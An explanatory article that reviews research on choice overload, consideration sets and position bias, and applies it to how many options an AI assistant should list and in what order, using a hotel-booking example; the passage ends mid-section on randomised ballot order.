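# How many options an AI assistant should present, and in what order

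## What does an assistant decide when it offers a shortlist?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers requests written in ordinary language. When people ask an assistant what to buy, where to stay or which treatment to consider, it usually replies with a handful of options in some order, and often names one as the best. These options are a *shortlist*, selected from a larger set that would fit the request. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers were studying how people choose from lists long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for the subject comes from their work.

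Suppose a traveller has three nights in an unfamiliar city and asks an assistant for a quiet hotel near the centre for under €150 a night. Forty hotels fit, and the traveller has heard of none of them. Requests like this are now routine. In *Marriott Begins Rollout of AI Trip Planner on Site and App*, O'Neill (2026) reported that Marriott began in June 2026 to roll out a chat tool that helps travellers pick from more than 10,000 hotels. Requests also tend to be brief. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Gemini, used product questions with a median length of eight words. Eight words leave no room to explain that a steep walk is fine but a shared bathroom is not, so the assistant has to decide much of what the request left open.

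### Five decisions in one answer

Here, an assistant can "decide" something without deliberating. If it lists five hotels, it has decided to offer five, whether or not anyone considered four or six. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) call language models "emergent choice architects" because a small set of options forms in the answer without anyone having picked them.

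The most consequential decision is which hotels to include. If the assistant shows five of forty suitable hotels, a traveller who knows nothing about the city won't notice that the other thirty-five are missing. Malthouse and colleagues make the same point about brands: people may never consider a brand that a model leaves out, even when it fits their needs.

The assistant also decides how many options to include. *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012) describes this as a balance, because more options make it more likely that one will suit the person but also take more work to evaluate. It suggests four or five as a reasonable starting point, provided that no option is "dominated" by another that is at least as good in every respect and better in some. The paper presents this as a rule of thumb. Whether extra options can do harm, an effect known as choice overload, is a separate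 empirical question.

The assistant also decides what order to list the hotels in, and people may favour an option because of its place in a list (position bias). It decides whether to mark one of the five as its pick, and whether to offer a way to see the other thirty-five. Johnson and colleagues favour starting with a limited set and letting people ask for more.

If forty hotels fit a request, an assistant can choose five of them in 658,008 ways. It can list each set of five in 120 different orders and highlight one hotel or none, which makes about 474 million possible shortlists of five. Every one of them could describe its hotels accurately. Accuracy is therefore a weak constraint on a shortlist, and an assistant that never states a falsehood can still send two identical travellers to different hotels.

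Offering the rest is harder for some assistants than for others. A hotel chain's chat tool has a catalogue, so it can answer "show me all of them". Malthouse and colleagues point out that a language model can produce recommendations without an explicit list of candidates, and that repeating the same question can produce different names in a different order. In that case, there is no list of the other thirty-five hotels to show. To find out what a model omits, the researchers had to define the set of competing brands independently of the model's answers. The forty hotels serve as that set here.

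### Why no presentation is neutral

*Choice architecture* is the way options are presented, including their number, order and labels. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term in 2008. In *Choice Architecture* (2012), Thaler, Sunstein and Balz call the person who creates the environment of a decision a choice architect. Johnson and colleagues extend the comparison with buildings, where whoever places the doors and staircases affects where people walk, intentionally or not.

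An assistant that tries to stay neutral by giving the traveller all forty hotels still has to put them in some order. An alphabetical list puts the Adler ahead of the Zentral. A random order is fair to the hotels over thousands of travellers, but each traveller still sees one particular hotel at the top. Sorting by price, though it looks objective, makes price very easy to compare and leaves quietness, which the traveller asked for, buried in the descriptions. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that people commonly screen options on a few attributes before comparing the remaining ones in detail, and that a format that makes one attribute easy to compare strengthens their preference for options that do well on it. The long list also leaves the traveller to narrow it down, probably by some quick rule such as ignoring everything after the first screen.

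Johnson and colleagues conclude that "there is no neutral architecture". Part of this is close to a matter of logic, because a list has a first item and something happens if the person does nothing. The rest of the claim, that any presentation will influence what people choose, is empirical, and experiments on each feature are needed to measure the influence. *Beyond nudges* catalogues tools and expressly leaves aside the theory of why they work and when anyone ought to use them. An assistant cannot avoid all influence, but this does not show that any particular influence is acceptable. Whether it is acceptable is a question about autonomy.

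### Recommendation, default and delegation

In everyday speech, people might say "the assistant suggested it", "it was the preset" or "the assistant chose it" about the same booking. The differences between these descriptions matter when interpreting the evidence.

A *recommended option* is one that the assistant marks or describes as its pick, but that the person must still choose. If the traveller reads "I'd go for the second one" and closes the window, no booking follows. A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In an ordinary chat shortlist, the default is that the traveller ends up with no hotel, which is easy to overlook. Defaults become more visible once the assistant can act, for instance if it will book the second hotel at six o'clock unless the traveller objects, or if the booking form arrives with the breakfast box already ticked. *Delegation* means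 letting the assistant make the choice, with or without the user's final approval.

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels between full human control and full computer control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints it. Five of the levels closely match what an assistant can do with the forty hotels.

| Level on the scale | With the forty hotels | Term |
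|---|---|---|
| The computer narrows the selection to a few | The assistant shows five hotels | Shortlist |
| The computer suggests one alternative | The assistant names one hotel, and the traveller books it or does not | Recommended option |
| The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The assistant picks a hotel and books it after a yes | Delegation with final approval |
| The computer allows a limited time to veto | The assistant books at six o'clock unless the traveller objects | Delegation with a default |
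| The computer acts, then informs the human | The traveller receives a confirmation | Delegation without approval |

Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. A refinement from 2000, which Shneiderman also describes, splits a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing, so that a person can hand over some stages and keep others. An assistant might read every review of all forty hotels, leave the decision entirely to the traveller, and then make the booking, which automates much of the task without delegating the choice.

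An assistant that can book a trip may still leave the choice to the traveller. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Booking.com's agent Lola can book trips, and *Google rolls out new travel features in AI mode* (Corry, 2026) describes hotel booking through Google Pay inside Google's AI search. Either could book an option the traveller picked from a list. In July 2026, the hotel groups Radisson and Motel 6 took a more cautious route with apps inside ChatGPT that help people find a hotel but don't take payment. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) describes these apps and cites research by the consultancy Accenture in which only 9% wanted an AI to buy for them. If that figure is roughly right, most assistants will probably keep offering shortlists for a while, even though the technology to go further exists.

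### Limited attention and the consideration set

The case for shortlists goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length. An assistant can send forty hotel descriptions with almost no effort, but the traveller needs an evening to read them.

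Since John Howard and Jagdish Sheth's work in 1969, consumer researchers have described buying as a process with at least two stages, in which people use a simple rule to cut the market down to a few candidates and then choose among those. The few options a person seriously weighs are called the *consideration set*. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990) collected measurements of its size in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*. Shoppers who could buy more than thirty shampoos considered a median of four. In a large database of market tests, the averages ranged from 2.2 brands of air freshener to 6.9 brands of beer. Definitions varied between the studies, but the sets were small under all of them.

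Hauser and Wernerfelt argue that considering only a few brands need not be laziness. In their model, a brand belongs in the set when the expected benefit of having it available exceeds the effort of thinking about it at each purchase. They treat the effort of first learning about the brand separately. An assistant can cut the effort of learning about forty hotels to nearly zero for the traveller, but it does much less to reduce the effort of comparing the ones it shows. However, Hauser and Wernerfelt's data concern things people buy repeatedly, where it helps to keep several brands in mind for different occasions. Our traveller books once, and wants several candidates mainly because neither the traveller nor the assistant knows yet which will suit.

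They also report a 1978 analysis by Hauser that estimated how much the narrowing matters. Knowing which brands people considered accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty about what they chose, and their measured preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22%. A rough calculation gives a similar picture for the hotels. If all forty were equally likely to be chosen, singling one out would take about 5.3 yes-or-no questions. An assistant that offers a shortlist of five has settled three of those questions before the traveller sees any options.

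The shortlist and the consideration set are still different things. The traveller may see five hotels and weigh only two, or add a sixth that a colleague mentioned. *Estimating Optimal Recommendation Set Sizes for Individual Consumers* (Scholz and Dorner, 2012) defines a perfect recommendation tool as one that shows exactly the person's consideration set, the options with the highest value to that person. This is a clear target, but reaching it requires knowing the person's tastes in some detail.

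In an early experiment on collecting those tastes from shoppers, Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, tested two aids in a simulated online store. One was a recommendation agent. Shoppers entered how important each product attribute was to them and the lowest level they would accept, and the agent returned a personalised list. The other was a comparison matrix, a table of products against attributes that shoppers could sort by any column. With the recommendation agent, people searched less, considered fewer but better products, and made better purchases. The matrix also led people to consider fewer but better products, and it improved some measures of decision quality.

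This is encouraging for shortlists because it shows that people can consider fewer options and still choose well. It does not show that fewer options are better in themselves, because the agent selected products using weights the shoppers had stated, so the set was better matched as well as smaller. A chat assistant that receives eight words has to guess most of those weights. Johnson and colleagues consider such tools highly beneficial, but add that the tools can also subtly shift choices through the products shown beside a recommended one or the attributes made prominent. A hotel assistant that asks about price and location, but never about noise, may lead the traveller to care less about noise.

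### Questions of fact and questions of taste

How to judge whether a choice was "better" depends on the kind of question. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant for the likely causes of a patient's symptoms. A later test may reveal the actual illness, and researchers can then count how often a list of five candidate diagnoses includes it. Adding a sixth candidate can't make the list less likely to include the right diagnosis, but it may make the doctor worse at picking it out.

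The hotel request has no single correct answer. Two travellers can send the same message, choose different hotels and both choose well, because one isn't bothered by noise and the other wants a view. Thaler and colleagues therefore count a choice as better when the person making it judges it to be better. Researchers who study matters of taste have to rely on indirect signs of a good choice, such as satisfaction, willingness to choose at all, or how often people pick a dominated option. A traveller picks a dominated option by booking a hotel that is more expensive, noisier and further out than another on the list, with no other reason to like it, and this is close to a factual mistake. Among the hotels that are not dominated, the choice depends on what the traveller cares about.

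Results do not transfer freely between questions of fact and questions of preference. Evidence that longer lists raise diagnostic accuracy is little help in predicting whether a traveller would be happier with eight hotels than with four. Many real requests involve both kinds of question. Which laptop has the longer battery life is a matter of fact, but the buyer has to decide whether the extra hours are worth the weight. With a medical treatment, the chances of recovery and of side effects are facts, though often uncertain ones, and the patient decides how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

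## Do more options lead to worse choices?

*Choice overload* occurs when adding options makes people less willing to choose, less satisfied with what they chose, or worse at choosing. In standard economic theory, an extra option can't leave people worse off, because they can ignore it. If one of five hotels suits a traveller, that hotel is still available when the list grows to forty. Most experiments on choice overload deal with matters of taste, so they measure people's willingness to choose and their satisfaction.

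### The jam study and its replications

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment at an upscale grocery store. They set up a tasting table with either six or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who approached it a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. More shoppers approached the table when it held 24 jams, but only 3% of those who saw the large display bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the small one (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*).

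The share of people who bought nothing rose from 70% to 97% when the table held 18 more jams. This breaks a basic rule of choice theory called regularity, which says that adding options can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one. Buying nothing was already an option, so its share should have stayed the same or fallen.

Iyengar and Lepper found something similar when they asked people to choose from six or 30 exotic chocolates. People who chose from 30 enjoyed the choice more, but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from six. Only 12% of them accepted a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48% of people who chose from six.

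The jam result comes from 249 people and the chocolate result from 67. Scheibehenne later repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found practically no difference between six jams and 24. Scheibehenne's doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, reported three replications in the field and the laboratory, with 850 people in total, and none showed overload. Greifeneder repeated the exotic chocolate experiment and also found no difference.

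The replications differed from the original study in country and in some details of the procedure. However, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd also ran closely matched experiments in Germany and the United States and found no cultural difference in overload. If a small change in procedure could remove a tenfold difference in purchases, the original result is a poor guide to how a traveller will react to a list of hotels.

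### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. They split the experiments into 63 conditions, for example by counting people who were familiar with the products separately from people who were not. The shorter lists had seven options on average and the longer ones 34.

To compare purchases with satisfaction ratings, the meta-analysis converted each result into an effect size, the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation within them. A positive number means people did worse with the longer list. The jam study's effect size was 0.77, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. The average over all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

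Although the average effect is near zero, the spread of results suggests that longer lists hurt in some conditions and help in others. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that 68% of the variation between conditions reflected real differences rather than chance, and that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about 30% of conditions have an overload effect larger than 0.2, and about 26% have a benefit from extra options larger than 0.2.

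These percentages depend heavily on a few experiments. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average effect stayed at zero, but the share of variation due to real differences fell to 22%. They also found signs of publication bias. Journal articles reported effects 0.27 higher, on average, than unpublished manuscripts did, and newer experiments were less likely to find overload.

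Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found stronger support for choice overload in 99 observations of 7,202 people. They identified four factors that make it more likely: uncertain preferences, a complex set of options, a difficult decision task and a goal of minimising effort. Each factor had a reliable effect, and the overall effect of longer lists was also significant once the analysis accounted for them.

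The two teams had already argued in print in 2010, when Chernev and colleagues published a comment on the earlier meta-analysis and the other team responded with *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*. In later reanalyses, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues found little support for overload in 2014, but McShane and Böckenholt found strong support in 2018 with a statistical method that models the observations from each study directly.

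The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that people with expertise or clear preferences do better with more options. They concluded that researchers had identified several conditions that are probably necessary for overload, but none that reliably produces it. Chernev and colleagues were more confident that the four factors predict when it will occur. Neither analysis supports a general rule that shorter lists are better. The average effect across experiments also depends on which experiments were run, and many researchers picked unfamiliar products because they expected overload there.

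### When do extra options hurt?

*Preference uncertainty* is how unsure people are about what they want. Someone choosing a hotel in an unfamiliar city may not know whether a view matters more to them than a short walk to the centre. A regular visitor who always stays near the station can skim forty hotels for the few that qualify, so a longer list is mostly more likely to include one that suits them.

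*Choice set complexity* describes how the options compare with one another. If one hotel is the cheapest, quietest and most central, picking it out of forty is not much harder than picking it out of five. But if the cheap hotels are noisy, the quiet ones are far out and the central ones have tiny rooms, each new hotel adds another trade-off.

*Decision task difficulty* comes from the circumstances of the choice. A traveller with ten minutes before boarding has a harder task than one with a free evening, even if both see the same list of hotels. The task is also harder if the list gives nine features for each hotel instead of three, or if the traveller must justify the choice to a companion.

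The *decision goal* is what the person wants from the list. Someone idly planning next summer may enjoy reading about forty hotels, but someone who wants to book a room with as little effort as possible gains less from each extra description and still has to read it.

Several experiments in the 2010 meta-analysis varied one of these conditions but kept the same two list lengths. The table gives the effect sizes Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated. Positive numbers again mean people did worse with the longer list.

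| Options | Harder condition | Effect | Easier condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | No ideal chocolate in mind | 0.72 | An ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | Six attributes for each pencil | 0.81 | One attribute | −0.12 |
| 6 or 30 MP3 players | Nine attributes for each player | 0.54 | Four attributes | −0.28 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | Time pressure | 1.21 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
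| 10 or 50 jelly beans | Pick one, then decide whether to buy | 0.22 | Decide whether to buy, then pick one | −0.67 |

These experiments are small, and the time-pressure comparison had only 21 people in each condition, so we can't put much trust in the exact numbers. Still, they show how real effects can cancel out. For the chocolates in the top row, if a third of a group had no ideal chocolate in mind and two-thirds did, the average effect would be about zero, even though the longer list affected both kinds of people.

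Overload is fairly likely for our traveller, because the hotels are unfamiliar, none is obviously best, and people who ask an assistant for help usually want to save effort. But an assistant can change some of these conditions without shortening the list. It can describe the hotels on the three features that matter to the traveller, or group them under headings such as "quiet but further out". Scheibehenne and colleagues describe a coffee experiment in which extra options lowered satisfaction only when the researchers had not sorted them into categories. Most experiments that found no overload didn't use categories, though, so sorting can't fully explain why only some experiments find it.

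### Too few and too many

Everyone agrees that a choice of two hotels can be better than one, so if overload exists, satisfaction must rise with the number of options and then fall, forming an inverted U. *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) uses this shape to explain why the experiments conflict.

On this account, a longer list improves the odds of a good match and offers variety and a sense of freedom. It also takes more effort to choose from, raises expectations, and gives people more to regret. The turning point is the number of options at which the drawbacks of adding another begin to outweigh the benefits.

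Nearly all overload experiments compare just two list lengths, often six and 24, which is too few to show whether satisfaction rises and then falls as lists get longer. Suppose a traveller's satisfaction depends only on how far the number of hotels listed is from that traveller's ideal number. A traveller whose ideal is 10 will prefer six hotels to 24, because six is four away and 24 is 14 away. One whose ideal is 20 will prefer 24, and one whose ideal is 15 will like both lists equally, because each is nine away. A researcher who tested only these two lengths would report overload for the first traveller, a benefit from more choice for the second and no effect for the third, even though all three would like a list of 40 less than either.

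Conditions such as time pressure could make the curve steeper or flatter, which changes how much the number of options matters, or move its turning point, which changes the best number. Zhang and Xu expect familiarity to move the turning point to the right, because people who know the products can look at more of them before the effort becomes a burden. They expect time pressure to make the curve steeper and move the turning point to the left. Browsing without intending to buy should mainly flatten the curve.

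They then proved that a particular pattern of contradictory results can arise only if satisfaction follows an inverted U and the turning point varies substantially between situations, and they found this pattern in the published experiments. This is good evidence that overload is real, but it is indirect because the experiments were not designed to trace a curve. A few experiments did test a range of numbers of options, such as two to 20 pens or five to 30 gift boxes, and their results also suggested an inverted U.

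Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for a curve in 2010 by plotting the effect in each condition against the length of its longer list, but the best-fitting curve explained only 2% of the variation. If Zhang and Xu are right, a single curve fits poorly because each experiment has a different turning point, and no one number of options is best for every request. A shortlist that suits a regular visitor with a free evening may be too long for a first-time visitor at the airport.

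### Experiments with real shoppers

Large field experiments avoid the small samples and low stakes of the laboratory work. *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 1.6 million consumers on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, the experiment ran for two months in 2020. Customers who asked a seller about a product and did not buy anything within five minutes received an automated message, and the researchers varied the number of products in it from one to four. The first was always the product the customer had asked about, and an algorithm picked similar products for the rest.

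Customers were more likely to buy something from a message with two products than from a message with one, but adding a third or fourth product made a purchase less likely. Long and colleagues attribute up to 64% of the drop to people who never clicked on any of the products, so the longer messages mostly put people off starting a comparison rather than confusing them partway through one.

The drop was larger for expensive products and for messages that arrived during the working week. It was largest for beauty products, electronics, and food and drink, and smaller for clothing and accessories. The researchers suggest that people may avoid choosing because they expect to regret a wrong choice, which would fit the larger drop for expensive products, but they did not establish the mechanism.

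These customers already had a product in mind, so a message with two products gave them one new suggestion. The closest parallel is a traveller who asks about a particular hotel, hesitates, and receives that hotel again with one alternative. Someone who starts with no candidates may well need more, so the experiment doesn't support showing two hotels as a general rule. It also measured purchases, which matter to a retailer but are an imperfect sign of a good choice, since some of the people who didn't buy may have been right not to.

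A field experiment with 23,165 shoppers at two online retailers tested whether recommender systems make choosing harder by filling a results page with products that are all attractive. The experiment altered the algorithm so that some shoppers saw only a few highly attractive products, followed by many less appealing ones. The two kinds of list appeared to work about equally well, so there was little sign that a long run of good options had been overloading shoppers.

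The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Long and colleagues changed the number of products, while the experiment at the two retailers changed how attractive the lower part of a long list was. The situations also differ, since Alibaba's customers received a message and had to decide whether to click, whereas people on a results page have already started looking. They can read the top few results and ignore the rest, although some people search too far down a ranked list.

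*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) offers a theory of why people might not start searching. It builds on a classic economics problem in which a person pays to open each closed box and has to decide when to stop. In this version, the person doesn't know how likely each box is to contain something good, and wants to minimise the greatest regret that could follow. The result comes from the fear of a "hidden treasure", a single excellent option that the person might reach only after wasting effort on all the others.

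As a simplified example, suppose a traveller knows that exactly one hotel on a list is outstanding and that finding it would be worth an hour of effort. Checking a hotel properly takes five minutes. If the traveller gives up at once, the regret is 55 minutes' worth, because the first five-minute check might have found the hotel worth 60. If the traveller is prepared to check every hotel, the worst case is that the outstanding one comes last. With five hotels, that wastes 20 minutes, so searching is the safer plan. With forty, it wastes 195 minutes, so giving up is safer. The two plans are equally safe at twelve hotels.

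The theory predicts that this fear is worst when the options look alike and nothing indicates where to begin. A recommendation can help by giving the person a starting point, and so can making some options easier to inspect than others. The theory fits the large share of people on Alibaba who never clicked, but so do other explanations, and it is a mathematical argument about one kind of cautious person.

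Other evidence from real spending favours longer lists. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that when shops reduced their range, sales sometimes rose but in many cases fell or did not change. In a field experiment, Ong (2021), in *Choice averse behavior and sampling risk*, found that extra varieties raised or lowered sales depending on how popular the product line was. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, let more than 2,248 people donate real money to British charities in an online experiment. A larger selection of charities improved both the donations and the donors' experience, and the researchers call the problem with short lists "choice deprivation". One possible reason is that many people already know which causes they care about, like the regular visitor who skims the hotel list for a familiar name.

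### Long lists from ChatGPT

People might react differently to a long list when it comes from a chatbot. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in five studies with American adults in early 2023, reported in *Decisions with ChatGPT*. In four, participants imagined asking for recommendations, looked at a list and rated it on seven-point scales. In the other, they chose which source they would consult. Participants never had to choose a song or a destination from a list.

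In one study, 265 people saw a list of 3, 10, 20 or 30 popular songs from ChatGPT. Average satisfaction rose steadily from 4.32 with three songs to 4.86 with 30. The upward trend was statistically significant, although the overall test for differences between the four groups was not. A follow-up with 315 people used lists of up to 60 songs. Their stated intention to buy a song rose from 3.32 with three songs to 3.83 with 60. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to people thinking the longer lists were more accurate.

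Participants also rated the number of songs on a scale where 4 meant "optimal" and 7 meant "too many". Ten songs scored 4.25 and 60 songs scored 5.41. People liked the list of 60 slightly better than the list of three, even though they considered it too long.

The other studies used sights in Kyoto. When ChatGPT recommended 3, 20 or 70 places, the average intention to visit them was 4.84, 5.05 and 5.28, compared with 5.64, 5.80 and 5.24 when the recommendations came from a friend who knew the city. Only the friend's recommendations became less appealing at 70, but the friend's list of three still scored higher than any list from ChatGPT. In a comparison with an online travel agency, increasing the list from 10 places to 60 lowered the agency's rating from 5.16 to 4.36 but made no difference to ChatGPT's.

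These results suggest that people tolerate long lists better from a chatbot than from a friend or a website. They are weaker evidence about lists of hotels, because the traveller needs only one hotel and has to reject every other one on the list. A visitor to Kyoto can see a dozen sights and a listener can enjoy thirty songs, so a longer list gives them more to use.

*ChatGPT for Trip Planning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how satisfied people are when ChatGPT shortens its own list of suggestions. Participants imagined a trip to Hong Kong and saw 15 or 30 suggestions. Half of them then imagined asking ChatGPT to narrow the list, and saw the four suggestions that remained. Average satisfaction was 6.08 for people who saw only the long list and 5.71 for those who also saw the shortened one. A second version, in which participants did not specify how many suggestions should remain,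 gave a similar result.

The effect of cutting the list depended on its original size. When ChatGPT cut 16 suggestions to four, satisfaction was 5.56, compared with 6.20 without the cut. Cutting eight suggestions to four made no significant difference. Shin and colleagues had predicted this, because the first cut discards twelve suggestions that might have been good and the second discards only four. Ratings of the recommendations' trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

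Who narrowed the options also mattered in a study about Key West, Florida. The 130 participants started with 15 activities. Some chose three themselves, and the others saw three that ChatGPT had chosen. The average intention to do the remaining activities was 5.77 for people who had chosen for themselves and 4.99 for the others. Part of this difference is to be expected, since people choosing for themselves will pick activities they like.

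None of this shows that people dislike short lists from a chatbot. In the Hong Kong studies, everyone who saw four suggestions had first seen the longer list, so they knew what ChatGPT had removed. An assistant that shows five hotels from the start doesn't remind the traveller of the other thirty-five, so it might avoid the bad reaction. The experiments are also dated. In early 2023, ChatGPT answered only in text and had no current information, and Shin and colleagues thought this was one reason people might not trust it to discard options. Participants rated imaginary trips, as they did in the work by Kim and colleagues.

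*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reduced its planned number of recommendations from six to four after people in the pilot said they felt overwhelmed. Participants had to choose among the recommendations, each of which came with an explanation written by a language model. This was feedback on a design, not a controlled comparison of four with six. Still, four is far fewer than the 60 songs that participants were content to receive in 2023, when they only had to rate the list.

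## How far does the order of a list steer the choice?

An assistant that lists five hotels has to put one of them first, and people favour the top of almost any written list. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* cites a 2014 analysis of Google in which the top result received 31% of all clicks and the first five more than two-thirds.

Those figures don't show how much the order itself matters. Google tries to put the best result first, so the top result attracts clicks both because it is better and because it is first. Similarly, if 40% of a travel site's customers book the first hotel on the page and 10% book the fifth, the gap could come from the hotels' quality, their position, or both. Collecting more booking data won't settle the question, because the better hotels will keep appearing at the top.

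Researchers isolate the effect of position by shuffling the list or swapping two of its items, so that similar people see the same hotel in different places. If people choose the hotel more often when it is at the top, its position is the reason.

Without such tests, a ranking can reinforce itself. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, warn that search engines could overpromote a page that happened to be popular early on. People click the page because it is at the top, and the engine keeps it there because people click it. An assistant that learned from its users' bookings could overpromote a hotel in the same way.

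### Swapped search results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded where students at Cornell University looked while they used Google to answer ten questions. In an initial study with 29 usable recordings, the students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. Either the first result was usually better, or the students trusted it because Google had put it there.

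To find out which, the researchers recruited another 22 students and altered Google's results pages before the students saw them. One group saw the normal order, one saw the top two results swapped, and one saw all the results in reverse order. None of the students suspected anything. Other people then judged how relevant each result looked.

The table combines the normal and swapped groups. It counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

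| Judges' verdict on the top two | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Students clicked the better result 34 times out of 36 when it came first, but only nine times out of 24 when it came second. However, only eleven students in these two groups had usable eye-tracking data, so a few people with strong habits could have shifted the totals a good deal.

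The students who saw the reversed page did look at more results, and their average click moved down from position 2.66 to 4.03. But *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), from largely the same research team, reports that students still succeeded less often with a worse order, so the extra scrutiny didn't fully make up for it. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) also found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page.

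Experiments with reversed lists have found order effects of different sizes. Keane and colleagues asked 30 science students in Dublin to answer 16 computing questions on an imitation of Google. The students chose Google's top result 70% of the time when it came first and 10% of the time when it came last. The tenth result's share of choices rose from 2% to 41% when it moved to the top.

Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the Cornell design with 25 students in Germany and found a smaller effect. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when shown first, 55% when shown second and 50% when shown last. Relevance had much more influence than position on what the students clicked, though position had more influence on where they looked.

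Most of the German students were studying library and information science or a related subject, and the researchers suspect that courses on web searching had helped them. The tasks may also explain part of the difference. Half of the German tasks asked for a particular page, such as a zoo's homepage, which is easy to recognise even at the bottom of a list. Many pages can answer "Who invented Java?", one of the Dublin questions, so a searcher has little reason to look past the first page that seems to answer it. Choosing from a list of hotels is more like the Java question, because several hotels could suit the traveller and none is obviously the right one.

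Position distorts clicks, but Joachims and colleagues found a way to infer preferences from them. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, that person probably preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with human judges 80.8% of the time, close to the 89.5% agreement between the judges themselves. Treating a click as a preference over the next result down is less reliable. Someone who clicked the top result every time would appear to agree with the judges 62.4% of the time, because Google usually ranks the better result higher. By the same logic, a traveller who reads about five hotels and books the third reveals more about their preferences than one who books the first.

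### Expedia's shuffled hotels

Most of the search tasks had a right answer, whereas choosing a hotel is largely a matter of taste. In *The Power of Rankings*, a doctoral dissertation that became a journal article in 2018, Ursu (2016) studied an experiment at the travel site Expedia. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months in 2012 and 2013, and for about a third of them Expedia listed the hotels in random order. The page showed 27 hotels on average, with their prices, star ratings and review scores, and people had to click on a hotel to see more pictures and read the reviews.

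In the random lists, people were more likely to click on hotels near the top, even though those hotels were no better on average than the rest. Hotels in the top five were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels below position 20. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for positions six to ten and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20.

Position affected which hotels people looked at, but not whether they booked one after clicking on it. The difference in purchases per click between the top five hotels and those below position 20 was 0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.28.

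Position still affected which hotels people booked, because people rarely book a hotel they haven't looked at. Moving a hotel ten places down a random list reduced its chance of being booked by more than a third of the average chance. INFORMS's *Do we really buy those ‘Top-Rated’ deals when we shop online?* (2018), a press release about the published article, answers both "yes" and "no" to whether rankings help sell products.

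In Expedia's normal lists, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more purchases per click. The random lists suggest that this happens because Expedia puts hotels that people like near the top, not because a high position persuades people to buy. Using the random lists, Ursu estimated that moving one place matters about as much, on average, as a $2.64 change in price. Earlier estimates made without random lists went as high as $35.

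The experiment also helps explain why position matters. On many pages, Expedia put an ad for an unnamed, discounted hotel in fifth place, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth. People had no reason to think less of that hotel, since it was still the fifth hotel on the list, but its click rate was about two percentage points lower. Ursu concludes that a hotel in a lower position takes more effort to reach, whatever quality people expect of it.

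The data leave out people who clicked on nothing, so we can't tell from them whether a random order made some people give up. Expedia also included disproportionately many searches that ended in a purchase. This doesn't bias the comparison between positions within the random lists, but it makes comparisons of purchase rates between the random and normal lists unreliable.

In a simulation based on the results, Ursu reordered the hotels by how much customers were likely to value them. Compared with Expedia's normal ranking, the new order nearly doubled the estimated benefit to customers, a gain of $28.69 on average. At least 40% of the gain came from customers spending less effort on searching. The new order also increased Expedia's simulated revenue, so steering people by order can benefit both the customer and the site. The estimated gain depends on the model of how people search, and Ursu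 notes that the model's search costs are implausibly large and hard to interpret.

### Randomised ballots

Voters also choose from a written list, and in some places officials set its order by lottery. Since 1975, California has drawn a random alphabet to order the candidates for statewide offices, then rotated the names from one district to the next. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used this lottery to study elections from 1978 to 2002 in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008).

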